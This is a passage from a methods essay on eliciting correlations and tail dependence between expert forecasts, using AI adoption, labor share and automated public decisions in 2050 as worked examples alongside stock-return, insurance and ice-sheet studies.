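All 25 failures in the middle column for adjusted uncertainty were correlations of exactly zero, from students who left their range unchanged. Some explained that learning one quantity would change their expectation of the other but not how sure they were of it. Rounding may explain some of the unchanged ranges, because a correlation of 0.3 narrows a range by less than 5%. It can't easily explain them for male and female life expectancy, which are closely related. Organizers should therefore not infer a correlation from spread alone.

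Direct calculation did best partly because of its design. It doesn't require students to state their overall uncertainty about *Y*, so their other answers can't contradict that figure, and the method can't produce a correlation above 1. This doesn't make its answers more accurate. Revie and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell which of a student's four correlations matched what the student believed. The methods also gave systematically different answers, with direct calculation producing a higher correlation than adjusted expectation 73% of the time.

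The vehicle question shows an advantage of direct calculation. Several students forgot that individual vehicles vary, so they gave one vehicle the same uncertainty as the average for all vehicles of its type. Direct calculation made them consider that variation separately. An AI expert could similarly underestimate her uncertainty about the labor share by thinking only about how far AI will spread.

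Revie and colleagues recommend direct calculation when it is natural to express one quantity in terms of the other, and adjusted expectation when it isn't. They advise against asking for a correlation, but Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found in *Assessing Dependence* that stated correlations were more accurate than five other methods. Revie and colleagues suggest this was because the participants had just taken a course on correlation. Clemen and colleagues also found that averaging several methods can improve accuracy, so an organizer with enough time might ask for both conditional medians and a correlation.

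### Learning a value or setting it

An expert can interpret "Suppose AI assists 90% of work hours" in two ways. She might imagine learning that this has happened, in which case she should also revise her beliefs about whatever caused it. Or she might imagine someone raising AI use to 90% while everything else stays as she expected. Eliciting a joint distribution requires the first interpretation, an observation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*). He writes the second, an intervention, as *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)).

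The two answers can differ widely. Suppose an expert thinks that AI progress has a correlation of 0.8 with AI-assisted hours and 0.6 with income not paid to workers, and that nothing else connects hours with income. If she learns that hours are at their 90% quantile, she should conclude that AI progress was probably fast and lower her median for the labor share from 52% to about 46%. If she instead imagines a tax credit that gets firms to use AI that much, she has learned nothing about AI progress, and her median should stay at 52%. An analyst who mistook the second answer for the first would record no dependence between hours and the labor share.

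This is why the question above asks the expert to imagine reading the figures in 2052. The facilitator can check how she understood it by asking, "Now suppose that a tax credit brought AI use up to 90% of hours, and that AI was exactly as capable as you expect. Would you give a different labor share?" If she answered 46% to the original question and answers 50% to this one, she attributes 2 points of the 6-point drop in labor share to AI use itself and 4 to the shared driver. If her two answers are the same, the facilitator should ask why.

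The follow-up is also useful by itself. A legislator who wants to know whether capping AI use would protect wages needs the answer about intervening, and can't get it from the joint distribution.

Experts can also update too much on a shared driver. If a question already assumes rapid AI progress up to 2030, being told that AI assists 75% of work hours in 2050 should not make an expert more confident in that assumption, though she may infer that progress continued after 2030. Organizers should remind her what the scenario fixes and what it leaves open.

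### Reversing the order

Dependence is symmetric, so the organizers can check her answers by swapping the indicators: "You are reading the final figures for 2050. The labor share was 39%. Name a share of AI-assisted hours that the true figure is as likely to be above as below." Her 10% quantile for the labor share is 39%, so with a correlation of -0.6, her median for AI-assisted hours should rise from 55% to about 76%.

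Suppose she says 60%. That is roughly the 57% quantile of her forecast for hours, which implies a correlation of only -0.14. She may have reasoned that low pay doesn't cause firms to use AI, and so treated the labor share as set from outside. Or she may have thought of other legitimate reasons for a low labor share, such as weaker unions. But those reasons weaken the link in both directions, so she should have moved less in her first answer too.

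The analyst should ask the reversed question after a break, when the expert no longer remembers her exact numbers. A small gap between the two correlations is not a concern, because people round their answers and a normal copula is only an approximation. If the gap is as large as -0.6 against -0.14, the analyst should ask the expert to explain both answers before she changes either. If she still stands by both, the analyst should run the rest of the calculation with each correlation and report how much the result changes.

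## Asking for a rank correlation, directly or through probabilities

Eliciting conditional quantiles can take 11 answers for each pair of indicators, or 132 answers for 12 important links. An analyst who assumes a normal copula needs only one number per pair, and organizers can ask for that number in several ways. The table shows how an expert would express one belief about two indicators in six formats. Her median forecasts for 2050 are that AI assists 55% of work hours and that 48% of income does not go to workers.

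| Format | Question | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct number | What is the rank correlation between the two indicators, from -1 to 1? | 0.57 |
| Verbal scale | How are the two related, from 1 (very strong negative) through 4 (no relationship) to 7 (very strong positive)? | 6 |
| Quadrant probability | What is the chance that both end above your medians or both end below them? | 70% |
| Exceedance probability | Suppose AI assists more than 55% of work hours. What is the chance that more than 48% of income does not go to workers? | 70% |
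| Joint probability | What is the chance that AI assists more than 55% of work hours and more than 48% of income does not go to workers? | 35% |
| Concordance probability | Imagine two separate versions of 2050. AI assists more work hours in version A. What is the chance that the share of income not paid to workers is also higher in A? | 70% |

The answers match exactly under a normal copula, apart from the 6, which is only the nearest point on its scale.

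### Landing on the same side of the medians

On a chart of possible futures, lines at the expert's two medians divide it into four quadrants. The quadrant probability is the chance that the future falls in the upper right or lower left quadrant, where both indicators are above their medians or both are below. If she considers the indicators independent, this probability is 50%.

One probability is enough to work out all four quadrants. Each indicator ends above its median in half of her futures, by definition. If both do so in 35% of futures, then only hours are high in 15%, only income is high in 15%, and both are low in the remaining 35%. The same figures give the answer to the exceedance question. Hours are high in 50% of futures and both are high in 35%, so income is high in 70% (35/50) of the futures where hours are high.

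The statistician William Kruskal wrote in 1958 that this was "perhaps the simplest measure of association between two random variables". Werner and colleagues argue in their 2017 review that it deserves more use in elicitation. It doesn't depend on the shape of the joint distribution, and it doesn't change if the organizers switch to a unit that keeps the values in the same order.

In the exceedance version, the expert may answer for one particular level of AI use instead of averaging over every level above her median. If she imagines that AI assists 56% of work hours, barely above her median, then income is about as likely to be low as high. The chance of high income is 69% at 74% of hours (her 75% quantile) and 82% at 90% of hours. The answer she should give is the average over every future above the median, which is 70%. The facilitator should tell her that the share of hours could be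 anywhere from just over 55% to nearly 100%.

To convert a quadrant probability *q* into the correlation *r* of a normal copula, the analyst uses

*r* = sin(π(*q* − 0.5)) = sin(0.2π) = 0.59.

The formula follows from the geometry of two lines that cross at an angle θ in the center of a round cloud of normally distributed points. Each point's positions along the two lines are normal variables with a correlation of cos θ. The positions have opposite signs only when the point lies in one of two wedges of angle θ, which together take up a fraction θ/π of the circle. If the signs agree 70% of the time, they differ 30% of the time, so θ is 30% of 180 degrees, or 54 degrees, and the correlation is cos 54°, or about 0.59.

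Spearman's correlation is then (6/π) × arcsin(*r*/2) = 0.57, and Kendall's is 2*q* − 1 = 0.4.

| Quadrant probability | Normal copula | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

Probabilities below 50% mirror these with the sign reversed, so 30% gives a normal correlation of -0.59. Small changes in the probability change the correlation a lot. An expert who hesitates between 65% and 75% is hesitating between Spearman correlations of 0.44 and 0.69. Reporting the result to more than one decimal place therefore isn't worthwhile, though the analyst can keep the second for calculations.

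### Why joint probabilities are harder

The joint question uses an unfamiliar scale, though its wording is only slightly different. For two events at their medians, 25% means independence and 50% is the maximum. An answer of 35% implies a Spearman correlation of 0.57, while 30% implies 0.30 and 40% implies 0.80. The quadrant question has a range twice as wide for the same beliefs, so an error of five points changes the correlation about half as much.

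People also misread the word "and". Werner and colleagues explain in their 2018 chapter that some take it to mean that the first event happens and then the second might, so they give a conditional probability. Suppose an expert thinks the indicators have a slight negative link, with a 45% chance of high income if hours are high. If she gives 45% as the joint probability, the analyst will compute a quadrant probability of 90% and a correlation of 0.95. The analyst could detect the mistake if her answer were above 50%, because the joint probability can't be that high.

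### A number or a word

Asking directly for the correlation takes a few seconds per pair, and any answer between -1 and 1 is possible for a single pair, but it is hard to know what the number means. Clemen and Reilly describe two variations for people with statistical training. The expert can pick the scatterplot that best matches her belief, or estimate what percentage of the variance in one quantity the other would explain. That percentage is the square of the correlation, so on the normal scale our expert should say about 35%. Someone who mistakes 35% for the correlation itself will badly understate the link.

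A verbal scale asks for less. On the seven-point version, the analyst converts a score *S* to a Spearman correlation with

ρ = (*S* − 4)/3.

A 5 becomes 0.33 and a 6 becomes 0.67, equivalent to quadrant probabilities of 61% and 74%. Our expert's 0.57 falls between them. The conversion is also arbitrary, since nobody has shown that one person's "strong" means the same as another's, or that the steps between the words are equal. A study could reasonably use such a scale to sort 45 pairs into strong and weak links, then ask a finer question about the strong ones.

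Engineers who study human error use words in another way. In a method that Swain and Guttmann published in 1983, the analyst classifies the dependence between two mistakes as zero, low, medium, high or complete, and each word stands for a value of *K* in

P(*B* given *A*) = (1 + *K* × P(*B*)) / (*K* + 1).

*K* is 19 for low dependence, 6 for medium and 1 for high. If *B* has a 10% chance by itself, as each of the adverse thresholds for the AI indicators does, its chance after *A* rises to 14.5%, 23% or 55%, respectively. This scale suits thresholds better than a correlation does, but it has no level for negative dependence, so an expert who expects a political backlash could not use it.

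### Two draws from a population

Kendall's correlation comes from comparing pairs of cases, and the concordance question asks about such a comparison. Clemen and Reilly give an example with two men chosen at random: if A is the lighter of the two, how likely is he to be the shorter one as well? If the answer is *P*, Kendall's correlation is 2*P* − 1 under any copula. (Organizers should copy this form of the question. The version in Werner and colleagues' review compares the two quantities with each other within each draw, which would mean asking whether a man's height is greater than his weight.)

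The question is easy because there are many men to choose from. For AI indicators, the natural population is countries, so an expert could be asked, "Pick two countries at random in 2050. AI assists more work hours in the first. What is the chance that the share of income that does not go to workers is also larger there?" But the answer measures how countries differ in one future, while the joint distribution for the United States describes how one country differs across possible futures. The two correlations can have opposite signs. For example, rich countries may have both more AI and stronger protection for pay, even if faster adoption in the United States goes with lower pay.

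The expert has to imagine two independent versions of 2050 to get the right quantity, as in the table at the start of the section. Clemen and Reilly show how awkward this becomes with a question about a single endangered population of tree frogs and the temperature of its habitat. They suggest that the method may be less useful for one-time events, such as global warming. The US labor share in 2050 is also a one-time event.

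The term "concordance probability" also causes confusion, because SHELF's software and instructions use it for the quadrant probability, the chance that both quantities fall on the same side of their medians. The concordance and quadrant probabilities are equal under a normal copula, so confusing them doesn't affect the calculation. Under other copulas they can differ, and an expert who has read about one version may answer the wrong question.

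### Tests on students and stock prices

In November 1997, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students to judge the correlations between three pairs of monthly stock returns. The students saw the distribution of each return but no scatterplots. Each student gave a direct correlation, a concordance probability, and a conditional percentile (the expected rank of one return given the rank of the other). The table shows their average answers, converted to correlations.

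| Pair | Actual | Direct | Concordance | Conditional percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Chrysler and an index of car companies | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler and the drug maker Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Average error of one student's answer | | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The students as a group put the pairs in the right order with every method, but individually they did much worse. Answering 0.74 for all three pairs would have given an average error of 0.26, hardly more than the students' own, although nobody could have known in advance that 0.74 was a good choice. The average of the direct answers was off by only 0.11, which fits the finding in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* that adding experts generally helps much more than adding methods.

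Whether an error of 0.25 matters depends on what the analyst wants to calculate. Clemen and Reilly changed the correlations by up to 0.25 in a model of an airline's decision to buy a plane, and in half of the cases the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original. The probability that several indicators are extreme together is much more sensitive. If each of the three adverse AI thresholds has a 10% chance of being passed and every Spearman correlation is 0.57, a normal copula gives a 2.1% chance that all three are passed. That chance falls to 0.8% if every correlation is 0.25 lower and rises to 4.5% if every correlation is 0.25 higher.

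After the pilot, Clemen and colleagues ran two larger studies of six methods, asking MBA students about height and weight and about stocks and stock indices. Direct estimates were the most accurate, varied least between people and seemed easiest to the participants. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often converted to impossible correlations. According to Werner and colleagues, conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency, while the verbal scale and concordance did fairly well on both. Training in a method helped, and so did experience with the quantities, though only somewhat.

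### A mixed result with 14 experts

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, compared asking for correlations directly with asking for exceedance probabilities on a harder problem. Nine graduate students with statistical training and five researchers assessed how sulfur dioxide from power stations relates to fine particles in Alabama's air. One data set followed real measurements. For the other, the experimenters changed the strength of the correlations and made one negative.

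Participants received both data sets a week before a half-day workshop. One group of seven answered exceedance questions about the realistic data and direct questions about the altered data, and the other group did the reverse. For the first exceedance question, participants considered the records in which one station's emissions were at or above their median, and said in how many of them particle pollution was also at or above its median. Later questions added conditions until all five emission measures were high. For the direct questions, participants gave one rank correlation and then said how large the others were relative to it.

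Each participant's answers implied seven correlations, some of which held other emissions fixed. The average error was 0.23 for direct answers about the realistic data and between 0.43 and 0.49 in the other three conditions. Comparing whole correlation matrices removed this advantage for direct answers. On a distance scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the direct answers averaged 0.52 and the exceedance answers 0.49 for the realistic data. For the altered data, the averages were 0.75 and 0.69. None of these differences was statistically significant.

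With the realistic data, individual distances varied more for direct questions (0.13 to 0.91) than for exceedance questions (0.35 to 0.72). In groups of seven, this difference could be chance. If it isn't, direct questions produce both the best and the worst answers, and an organizer who can't tell which experts answer well may prefer exceedance questions for their narrower range.

Morales-Nápoles and colleagues also tested how well participants judged their uncertainty about single quantities. The best performer in one group on that test had one of the worst results for dependence, a distance of 0.88 on the realistic data. Organizers therefore can't assume that someone with a good record of forecasting single quantities will also be good at judging dependence.

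### Why AI indicators are a harder case

Werner and colleagues suspect that familiarity with the quantities being judged partly explains why direct questions do well in some studies and badly in others. They point to weather forecasters, who became accurate judges of correlation because they got frequent feedback. Most people know from experience that tall people tend to be heavier, and MBA students have seen stock charts. The participants in the Alabama study had never judged those power stations before, but they had the data in front of them.

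No one has repeated observations of 2050 from which to learn how its indicators move together. An expert on AI and wages may know a lot about how firms adopt software, but she has never estimated the correlation between AI-assisted hours in 2050 and the labor share and then learned whether she was right. The published error of about 0.25 is therefore better read as the error people make under good conditions than as a forecast of how AI experts will do.

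The experiments still help in choosing a format. If joint probabilities confuse students who are judging height and weight, that format is unlikely to work better for automated benefit claims. The advantage of asking for correlations directly is less likely to carry over, because it may have depended on respondents knowing both the statistics and the subject.

### When theory fills the gap

Without data, experts have to rely on their theories. Dennis Jennings, Teresa Amabile and Lee Ross reported in 1982 that people who looked at data often missed moderate correlations, but readily claimed strong ones when they had only a theory. An expert who has just read an argument that wages and political influence will fall together also has a theory but no data.

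Illusory correlation, the belief in a link that isn't in the evidence, can affect a whole profession. In the 1960s Loren and Jean Chapman found that clinicians saw relations between symptoms and personality traits that were absent from the data. Averaging the judgments of many clinicians would not have removed the error, because they shared it. AI researchers who have all read the same few scenarios could share one too. Before asking for a number, a facilitator can ask each expert to describe a plausible 2050 in which AI use and workers' share of income are both high, and another in which both are low. If an expert can't think of either, the strong correlation she gives may reflect a lack of practice in imagining such futures.

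A causal story also distorts conditional judgments. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 165 people whether it is more likely that a girl has blue eyes if her mother does, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter does. The two are equally likely, as 75 people said, but 69 chose the first and only 21 the second. An expert may similarly give a higher probability for low pay given high AI use than for high AI use given low pay, although the two must be equal when "high" and "low" mean above and below the median. Asking for both probabilities, as with conditional quantiles, will reveal this inconsistency.

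Asking about medians also protects against confusing a conditional probability with its inverse. Researchers have studied this error mostly in medicine, where doctors mistake the chance of a positive test given the disease for the chance of the disease given a positive test. When both events have a 50% chance, the two conditional probabilities are equal, so confusing them doesn't change the answer. They differ when the thresholds are at different percentiles. With our expert's normal copula, there is an 89% chance that income is above its median if AI-assisted hours are in the top tenth of her forecast, but only an 18% chance that hours are in the top tenth if income is above its median. Questions about extreme values therefore need more careful wording.

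People also give too much weight to cases in which both things happen. In a 1963 study by Jan Smedslund, medical staff judging how a symptom related to a disease tended to concentrate on patients who had both and neglect those who had neither. Later work found the same tendency. An expert might likewise picture futures with high AI use and low pay but forget those in which AI stalls and pay holds up. Both kinds count equally toward a quadrant probability. A facilitator can draw the four quadrants and ask the expert to divide 100 futures among them, which makes the neglected quadrant hard to miss.

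Erlick and Mills found in 1967 that some people judged negatively correlated quantities to be unrelated. It is therefore safer to ask about the share of income *not* paid to workers, which most experts will expect to rise with AI use, than about the labor share.

### The dispute over direct questions

Several authorities consider direct questions about correlation unreliable, among them Joseph Kadane and Lara Wolfson, and Max Henrion and Granger Morgan. One objection is that no measurement in 2050 will reveal a correlation, whereas a quadrant probability refers to an event that will either happen in 2050 or not. Clemen and colleagues reply with their results, in which people who gave a correlation came closer to the data than people who gave probabilities.

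The two sides also disagree about what the evidence shows. Clemen and Reilly cite a 1982 study by Gokhale and Press as showing that people with statistical training can judge a correlation from a scatterplot reasonably well. Werner and colleagues cite the same study as concluding that even trained statisticians find this difficult. They also mention a 1997 experiment by Meyer, Taieb and Flascher in which people looking at scatterplots seemed to judge how far the points were from a perfect relation, which isn't quite the same as the correlation.

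Much of this dispute concerns reading a correlation from data or remembering one. An AI expert has a different task, because there is no true correlation to recover and her number only has to represent what she believes. The relevant tests are whether she gives a similar answer a week later, whether it fits her other answers, and whether she recognizes her view when she sees what the number implies. The experiments provide little evidence on the first and third tests, but they show that answers in some formats are often inconsistent. This is a good reason to avoid asking for joint probabilities, but people who understand correlations can still be asked for them directly.

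A sensible default is to ask first for the quadrant or exceedance probability, since a benefits administrator can give one without having studied statistics and it makes sense for a single country in a single year. Economists who work with correlations every day can also give a correlation directly.

### Training and a second format

Training should use the exact questions that experts will face. Werner and colleagues recommend explaining what the wording means before warning about biases, because many errors start with a misunderstanding. Training should explain that "given" means restricting attention to some of the futures, and that it doesn't imply an order in time or a cause. Even a common textbook phrase for independence, that one variable "has no effect" on another, can suggest causation.

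Practice questions should have answers that the organizers can look up. The organizers could ask about pairs such as the yearly changes in unemployment and in wages, and show a scatterplot after each answer. Half an hour of practice will reveal who mistakes 50% on the quadrant scale for a moderate link. Counts may be easier than percentages: "Think of 100 versions of 2050 in which AI assists more than 55% of work hours. In how many does more than 48% of income not go to workers?"

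Clemen and Reilly advise combining formats. Two formats are most informative together when they are prone to different errors. A direct number and a verbal scale both reflect a general impression, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A quadrant probability and a conditional median require the expert to think in different ways. Our expert's quadrant probability of 70% implies a normal correlation of 0.59. With that correlation, her median for income not paid to workers should rise from 48% to about 56% if AI assists 90% of work hours. If she says 50% instead, that implies a correlation of 0.15 and a quadrant probability of 55%, rather than the 70% she gave.

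The facilitator can then show her a scatterplot for each correlation, each with 200 simulated futures drawn from her own marginal forecasts. In the plot for 0.59, about 60 of the futures have one indicator above its median and the other below, compared with about 90 in the plot for 0.15. She may see at once that one plot is wrong, or settle on a correlation in between. The record should include both original answers and her reason for changing them. When time is short, the facilitator should ask the second question only about the pairs that most affect the final result.

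## Choosing a copula and asking about extremes

A quadrant probability describes where two indicators fall relative to their medians. Converting it into the likelihood of joint extremes requires a copula, which so far has been the normal copula. An expert can give exactly the quadrant probability that a normal copula implies and still disagree completely with what that copula implies about extremes.

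Suppose an expert thinks that in 4% of futures AI takes over most paid work and most of government. In those futures, income not paid to workers and automated public decisions are both in the top 5% of her forecasts. In all other futures, she considers the two unrelated. When one is above its median, the other is too 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they were independent. A normal copula fitted to that 52% gives less than a 7% chance that one is in its top 5% when the other is, while her beliefs imply 80%.

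### Five copulas with the same correlation

The copulas below all have a Kendall correlation of one third. Each cell gives the chance that the second indicator falls in the stated top part of its forecast, given that the first falls in the same part of its own.

| Copula | Top half | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 67% | 18% | 10% | 2% | 0 |
| Normal, correlation 0.5 | 67% | 32% | 24% | 13% | 0 |
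| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 67% | 38% | 34% | 29% | 0.25 |
| Gumbel | 67% | 46% | 44% | 42% | 0.41 |
| Reverse Clayton | 67% | 53% | 51% | 50% | 0.50 |

If the indicators were independent, the values would be 50%, 10%, 5% and 1%. The quadrant probability is the same in every row, so we cannot distinguish these copulas by asking about medians.

The last column is the coefficient of upper tail dependence. Torre, Marelli and colleagues (2018), in *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*, define it as the value that these chances approach as the threshold *q* moves toward the very top:

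λ = lim (1 − 2*q* + *C*(*q*, *q*)) / (1 − *q*) as *q* → 1.

The numerator is the probability that both indicators are above their *q* quantiles. For the Gumbel copula, *C*(*q*, *q*) is *q* raised to the power 2^(1/θ), and Kendall's correlation is (θ − 1)/θ, so a correlation of one third means θ = 1.5. At the 90% quantile, *C* is 0.846. If one indicator is above that quantile, the chance that the other is too is (1 − 1.8 + 0.846)/0.1, or 46%. As *q* approaches 1, this chance falls to 2 − 2^(1/1.5), or 41%.

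The lower coefficient measures the same thing at the low end of the forecasts. It is 0.5 for the Clayton, 0.25 for the t copula, and zero for the normal and the Gumbel. The reverse Clayton is the Clayton with its upper and lower tails swapped.

A tail dependence coefficient of zero is easy to over-interpret. Torre and colleagues write that normal copulas assign negligible probabilities to joint extremes, but this is true only very far into the tails. The normal copula in the table still gives a 24% chance that one indicator is in its top 5% when the other is, almost five times the figure for independence.

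For income not paid to workers and automated public decisions, the copulas correspond to different beliefs about the future:

- Normal: the two share a driver, but the more extreme one of them is, the more likely it is that something peculiar to it was also at work. A record share of income bypassing workers would probably owe something to tax law or weak unions, which have little effect on benefit offices.
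- t: what is uncertain is how turbulent the next decades will be. In some futures everything ends far from its median, so joint extremes are more common at the top and at the bottom.
- Gumbel: the link is looser in benign futures and holds up in the worst ones. This suits someone who thinks that the economy and the state start to drag each other down only after people have lost much of their influence.
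- Clayton: if AI stalls, both indicators stay low for the same reason. If it succeeds, each depends on its own politics.

I would not dismiss the last of these, although it is the least alarming.

These readings assume that both indicators are already scored so that higher values are worse. The choice of copula also affects the full scenario. The chance that all three indicators pass their 10% thresholds is 1.6% with a normal copula and 3.5% with a Gumbel copula.

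### Asking at more than one threshold

The most direct way to learn the shape of the dependence is to repeat the exceedance question at a higher quantile. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Judgment research coda*, describes asking glaciologists for the chance that *Y* is above its median if *X* is above its own, and then for the same chance with 95% quantiles in place of the medians. The analyst then chooses among the normal and Frank copulas, which have no tail dependence, and the Gumbel and reverse Clayton copulas, which do.

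For the AI indicators, the second question might be: "Suppose more than 60% of income does not go to workers, which you gave a 10% chance. How likely is it that software alone makes more than half of public-service decisions, which you also gave 10%?" If an expert answered 67% about the medians, an answer of 30% to this question is close to the normal row of the table, while 45% is close to the Gumbel row.

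One such answer isn't enough, because a stronger correlation can produce nearly the same answer as tail dependence. A normal copula with a quadrant probability of 75% gives 47% at the top 10%, slightly more than the Gumbel's 46%. If the expert's first answer was eight points too low, an analyst could wrongly conclude that she believes in tail dependence. The two copulas differ clearly only at higher thresholds. The normal one falls to 40% at the top 5% and 27% at the top 1%, while the Gumbel stays above 40%. Answers that stop falling as the threshold rises are evidence of tail dependence, so the expert needs to answer for at least two high thresholds.

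Experts may find it hard to judge joint extremes precisely enough to choose between copulas. An interviewer might ask, "Take the ten futures out of 100 in which the most income bypasses workers. In how many of them is automation of public decisions also among its ten highest values?" The answer is one under independence, about three under the normal copula, and four or five under the Gumbel copula. Few people will have a stable opinion on whether the answer is three or four, though they may well have one on whether it is one or seven.

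### Starting from causes

An expert will do better if she first lists what could cause an extreme value. Suppose, using invented numbers, she learns that the share of income not going to workers is above 65%, which is in the top 5% of her forecast. She names three explanations and judges how likely each one is. Then she judges how likely the indicator for automated decisions is to be in the top 5% of its own forecast under each explanation.

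| Why so little income goes to workers | Chance of this explanation | Decisions also extreme | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most work that people were paid for | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Workers lose bargaining power, with ordinary AI | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Firms and tax law shift pay into ownership | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 34%, which matches the t copula's figure. If she repeats the exercise for the top 1% and decides that only the first explanation in the table could push the share that far, her figure rises to 60%. This means she believes in strong tail dependence, even if she doesn't know the term. If more extreme values instead require several unrelated things to go wrong at once, the chance should keep falling.

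Arbenz and Canestraro (2012), in *Estimating Copulas for Insurance from Scarce Observations, Expert Opinion and Prior Information*, note that people give an event a higher probability when they hear more details about it. For example, the chance they give to death from natural causes is usually smaller than the sum of their separate estimates for heart disease, diabetes and other natural causes. The probabilities of the explanations in the table must therefore add up to 100%, including a row for causes the expert hasn't thought of.

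Arbenz and Canestraro mainly propose a way to combine such judgments with other evidence. They treat the strength of dependence, expressed as Kendall's correlation or the tail coefficient, as an unknown number. They take a starting distribution for this number from a prior source, such as an insurance regulator's guideline. They then use Bayes' theorem to update that distribution with any joint observations and the experts' estimates, giving less weight to experts who are more uncertain. There are no joint observations for 2050, so the result depends only on the prior and the experts, and an analyst should check how much it changes under a different prior.

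### Filling in what the expert didn't say

Even after several questions, infinitely many joint distributions fit an expert's answers. An analyst can choose among them by assuming a particular form of dependence, such as a Gumbel or a t copula. Another option is the minimum-information copula, which is the distribution closest to independence among those that match every answer. When the answers are exceedance probabilities, this copula spreads the probability evenly within each rectangle marked out by the thresholds.

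The minimum information rule strongly affects the probability of joint extremes, even though it sounds neutral. Suppose the expert has given only her quadrant probability of 67%. The rule then spreads a third of the probability evenly over the upper right quadrant. The square in which both indicators are in their top 10% covers a twenty-fifth of that quadrant, so it receives 1.3%, compared with 3.2% under the normal copula. An analyst who uses minimum information without asking about the tail has in effect assumed that extremes are nearly unrelated.

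*Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018), by Werner and co-authors, combines the rule with a fixed order of questions that moves step by step into the tail. With income and decisions, the expert would give:

1. the chance that decisions are above their median, given that income is above its median;
2. the chance that decisions are above their median, given that income is in its top 5%;
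3. the chance that income is above its median, given that decisions are in their top 5%;
4. the chance that decisions are in their top 5%, given that income is in its top 5%.

Three more questions can repeat the process for the top 1%. Each question has only one condition, so the expert never has to imagine several things at once. Before each answer, the facilitator tells her which values remain possible. For example, if she gave 40% in step 2, her answer to step 4 can't exceed 40%. A linear program finds these limits. It has at most 12 unknowns and nine constraints, however many questions she has already answered. She can stop at any point, and the minimum-information rule determines whatever she left unspecified.

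The paper tries this on terrorism insurance. Sixteen specialists forecast the number of attacks in 2017 in Central Asia (median 73) and Western Europe (median 62). A professional from the same field, possibly one of the sixteen, accepted the group's forecasts and then answered six questions about dependence. To prepare, the expert imagined a year with more than 199 attacks in Central Asia, identified already visible triggers that could lead to it, and considered how those triggers would affect Western Europe. The expert concluded that attacks in the two regions were close to independent, because local separatists were active in one and mainly Islamist groups in the other.

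The numbers in the manuscript don't support this. The expert's first answer is 50%, which is consistent with independence. But given more than 199 attacks in Central Asia, the expert puts the chance of an above-median year in Western Europe at 3%, where independence would again give 50%. Under the same condition, the chance of more than 197 attacks in Western Europe is 2.5% and the chance of more than 225 is 4%. This is impossible, because any year with more than 225 attacks also has more than 197, and the stated limits should prevent this mistake. Some of the figures may be misprints. Either way, the example shows how the procedure works but gives no reason to trust the answers it produces. An organizer who adopts the method should have software reject answers outside the limits.

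### Ice sheets

The closest precedent for asking about the tails of slow, unprecedented change comes from glaciology. How much the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea levels depends on snowfall, meltwater and the ice that slides into the ocean. Satellites have measured these for only about 25 years, and nobody has observed them in a world 5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times.

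Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, questioned 22 specialists at two workshops in 2018. The specialists gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each process on each ice sheet. They then answered both of Aspinall's questions, in numbers or in words, for about a dozen pairs that the organizers had selected from 36. Tail dependence was new to many of the specialists, so they first saw a presentation on it.

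The briefing note explained the idea with two Greenland glaciers more than 1,200 km apart. In ordinary years, each loses ice according to local weather, so their losses are largely uncorrelated. A very large loss at one suggests large-scale warming, which would affect the other too. The table of causes above uses the same reasoning.

| 95% quantile of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level | Independent | Medians only | Medians and tails |
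|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 3 °C of warming, by 2100 | 72 cm | 75 cm | 79 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues, 5 °C, by 2300 | 823 cm | | 966 cm |
| Reanalysis, 5 °C, by 2100 | 148 cm | | 165 cm |

Bamber and colleagues summarize the effect as an increase of roughly 15%. In the pilot, the tail answers added about as much as the median answers, though these figures rest on only the two experts who had done best on test questions. The third row comes from *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024), whose charts also include a version fitted to the median answers alone. With the tail answers included, dependence left the mean almost unchanged and lowered the median from 48 to 44 cm, so it moved probability toward both ends. Kurowicka and colleagues also report that dependence raises the chance of more than 2 meters from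 1% to 4.8%, but I would not quote this because I find it hard to reconcile with their 95% quantile of 165 cm.

The 9 to 17% effect, which may seem small for so much work, is on a sum, and a sum can be large because just one ice sheet melts a great deal. Gradual disempowerment requires several indicators to be extreme at once, and dependence affects that probability much more.

The verbal scale is too coarse for the tail question. In the reanalysis, "independent" stands for a 5% chance and the next step up, "weak positive", stands for 30%. A normal copula with a quadrant probability of 60% would give 15%, which falls between the two. An expert with that ordinary belief has to round down to independence or up to marked tail dependence.

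The analysts also sometimes had to add beliefs that the experts had never expressed. When an expert saw no link at the medians but a link in the tail, Kurowicka and colleagues used a t copula with zero correlation. This gives the desired 30% chance that *Y* is in its top 5% when *X* is, but by symmetry it gives the same chance that *Y* is in its *bottom* 5%. For the AI indicators, this would mean that when almost no income goes to workers, public services are as likely to be barely automated as extremely automated. The facilitator should ask about the opposite corner before accepting such a fit.

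The test questions covered only single quantities, so they can't yet show whether the glaciologists judged dependence well. Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dependence between the ice-sheet components of sea-level rise*, found that the ice sheets' shared response to global temperature produces little dependence between them, but computer models of the ice suggest a strong link between East and West Antarctica. They estimate that the choice of rank correlation can change the 95% quantile of the total by about half. AI forecasters have no comparable models of benefit offices.

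### The normal copula as a default

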